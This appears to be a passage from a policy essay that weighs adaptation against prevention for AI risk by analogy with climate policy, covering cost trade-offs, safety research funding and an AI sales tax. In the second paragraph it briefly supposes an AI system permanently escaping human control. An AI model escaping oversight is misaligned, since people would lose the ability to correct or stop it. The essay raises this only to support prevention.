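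The old suspicion of adaptation had some basis. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 10% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, for an average annual loss of $1 billion. Stricter control of models would halve the chance, and better backup systems would halve the damage. Either measure alone saves $500 million, but adding the other saves only another $250 million. If each costs $200 million, the government should do both. If each costs $300 million, only one is worth paying for, and a company that dislikes controls will recommend the backup systems.

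Neither field has done nearly enough adaptation to make prevention no longer worthwhile. Amanda Carrico and colleagues (2015) found little sign that Americans who read about adaptation became less willing to cut emissions. The more serious limit on adaptation is that some harms leave nobody able to recover. Backup systems help after a cyberattack, but they would be little use against an AI system that had permanently escaped human control.

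### What one country or campaign can do alone

Adaptation is the easiest of these lessons to use without a treaty. A country that protects its own hospitals and power grid keeps most of the benefit, so it has little reason to wait for others. The climate record is also a reason for campaigners not to oppose preparation out of fear that it will weaken the case for prevention.

Funding safety research also works when one country acts alone, as subsidising solar power did for Germany, although other countries will benefit from the results without paying. The money should go to methods that companies would not develop for their customers anyway, and the researchers should publish their findings unless doing so would help attackers.

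An AI equivalent of a carbon price does worst on the six-question test, because AI has no unit of harm to charge for. A country acting alone can still tax AI for revenue. The new Congress could use budget reconciliation to pass a small tax on AI sales and spend part of the revenue on testing, public research and wage insurance. It probably could not add safety rules to the same bill, because reconciliation excludes provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. A requirement to test models would need a separate law and, under the Senate's usual rules, 60 votes, so its sponsors would need some Republican support.
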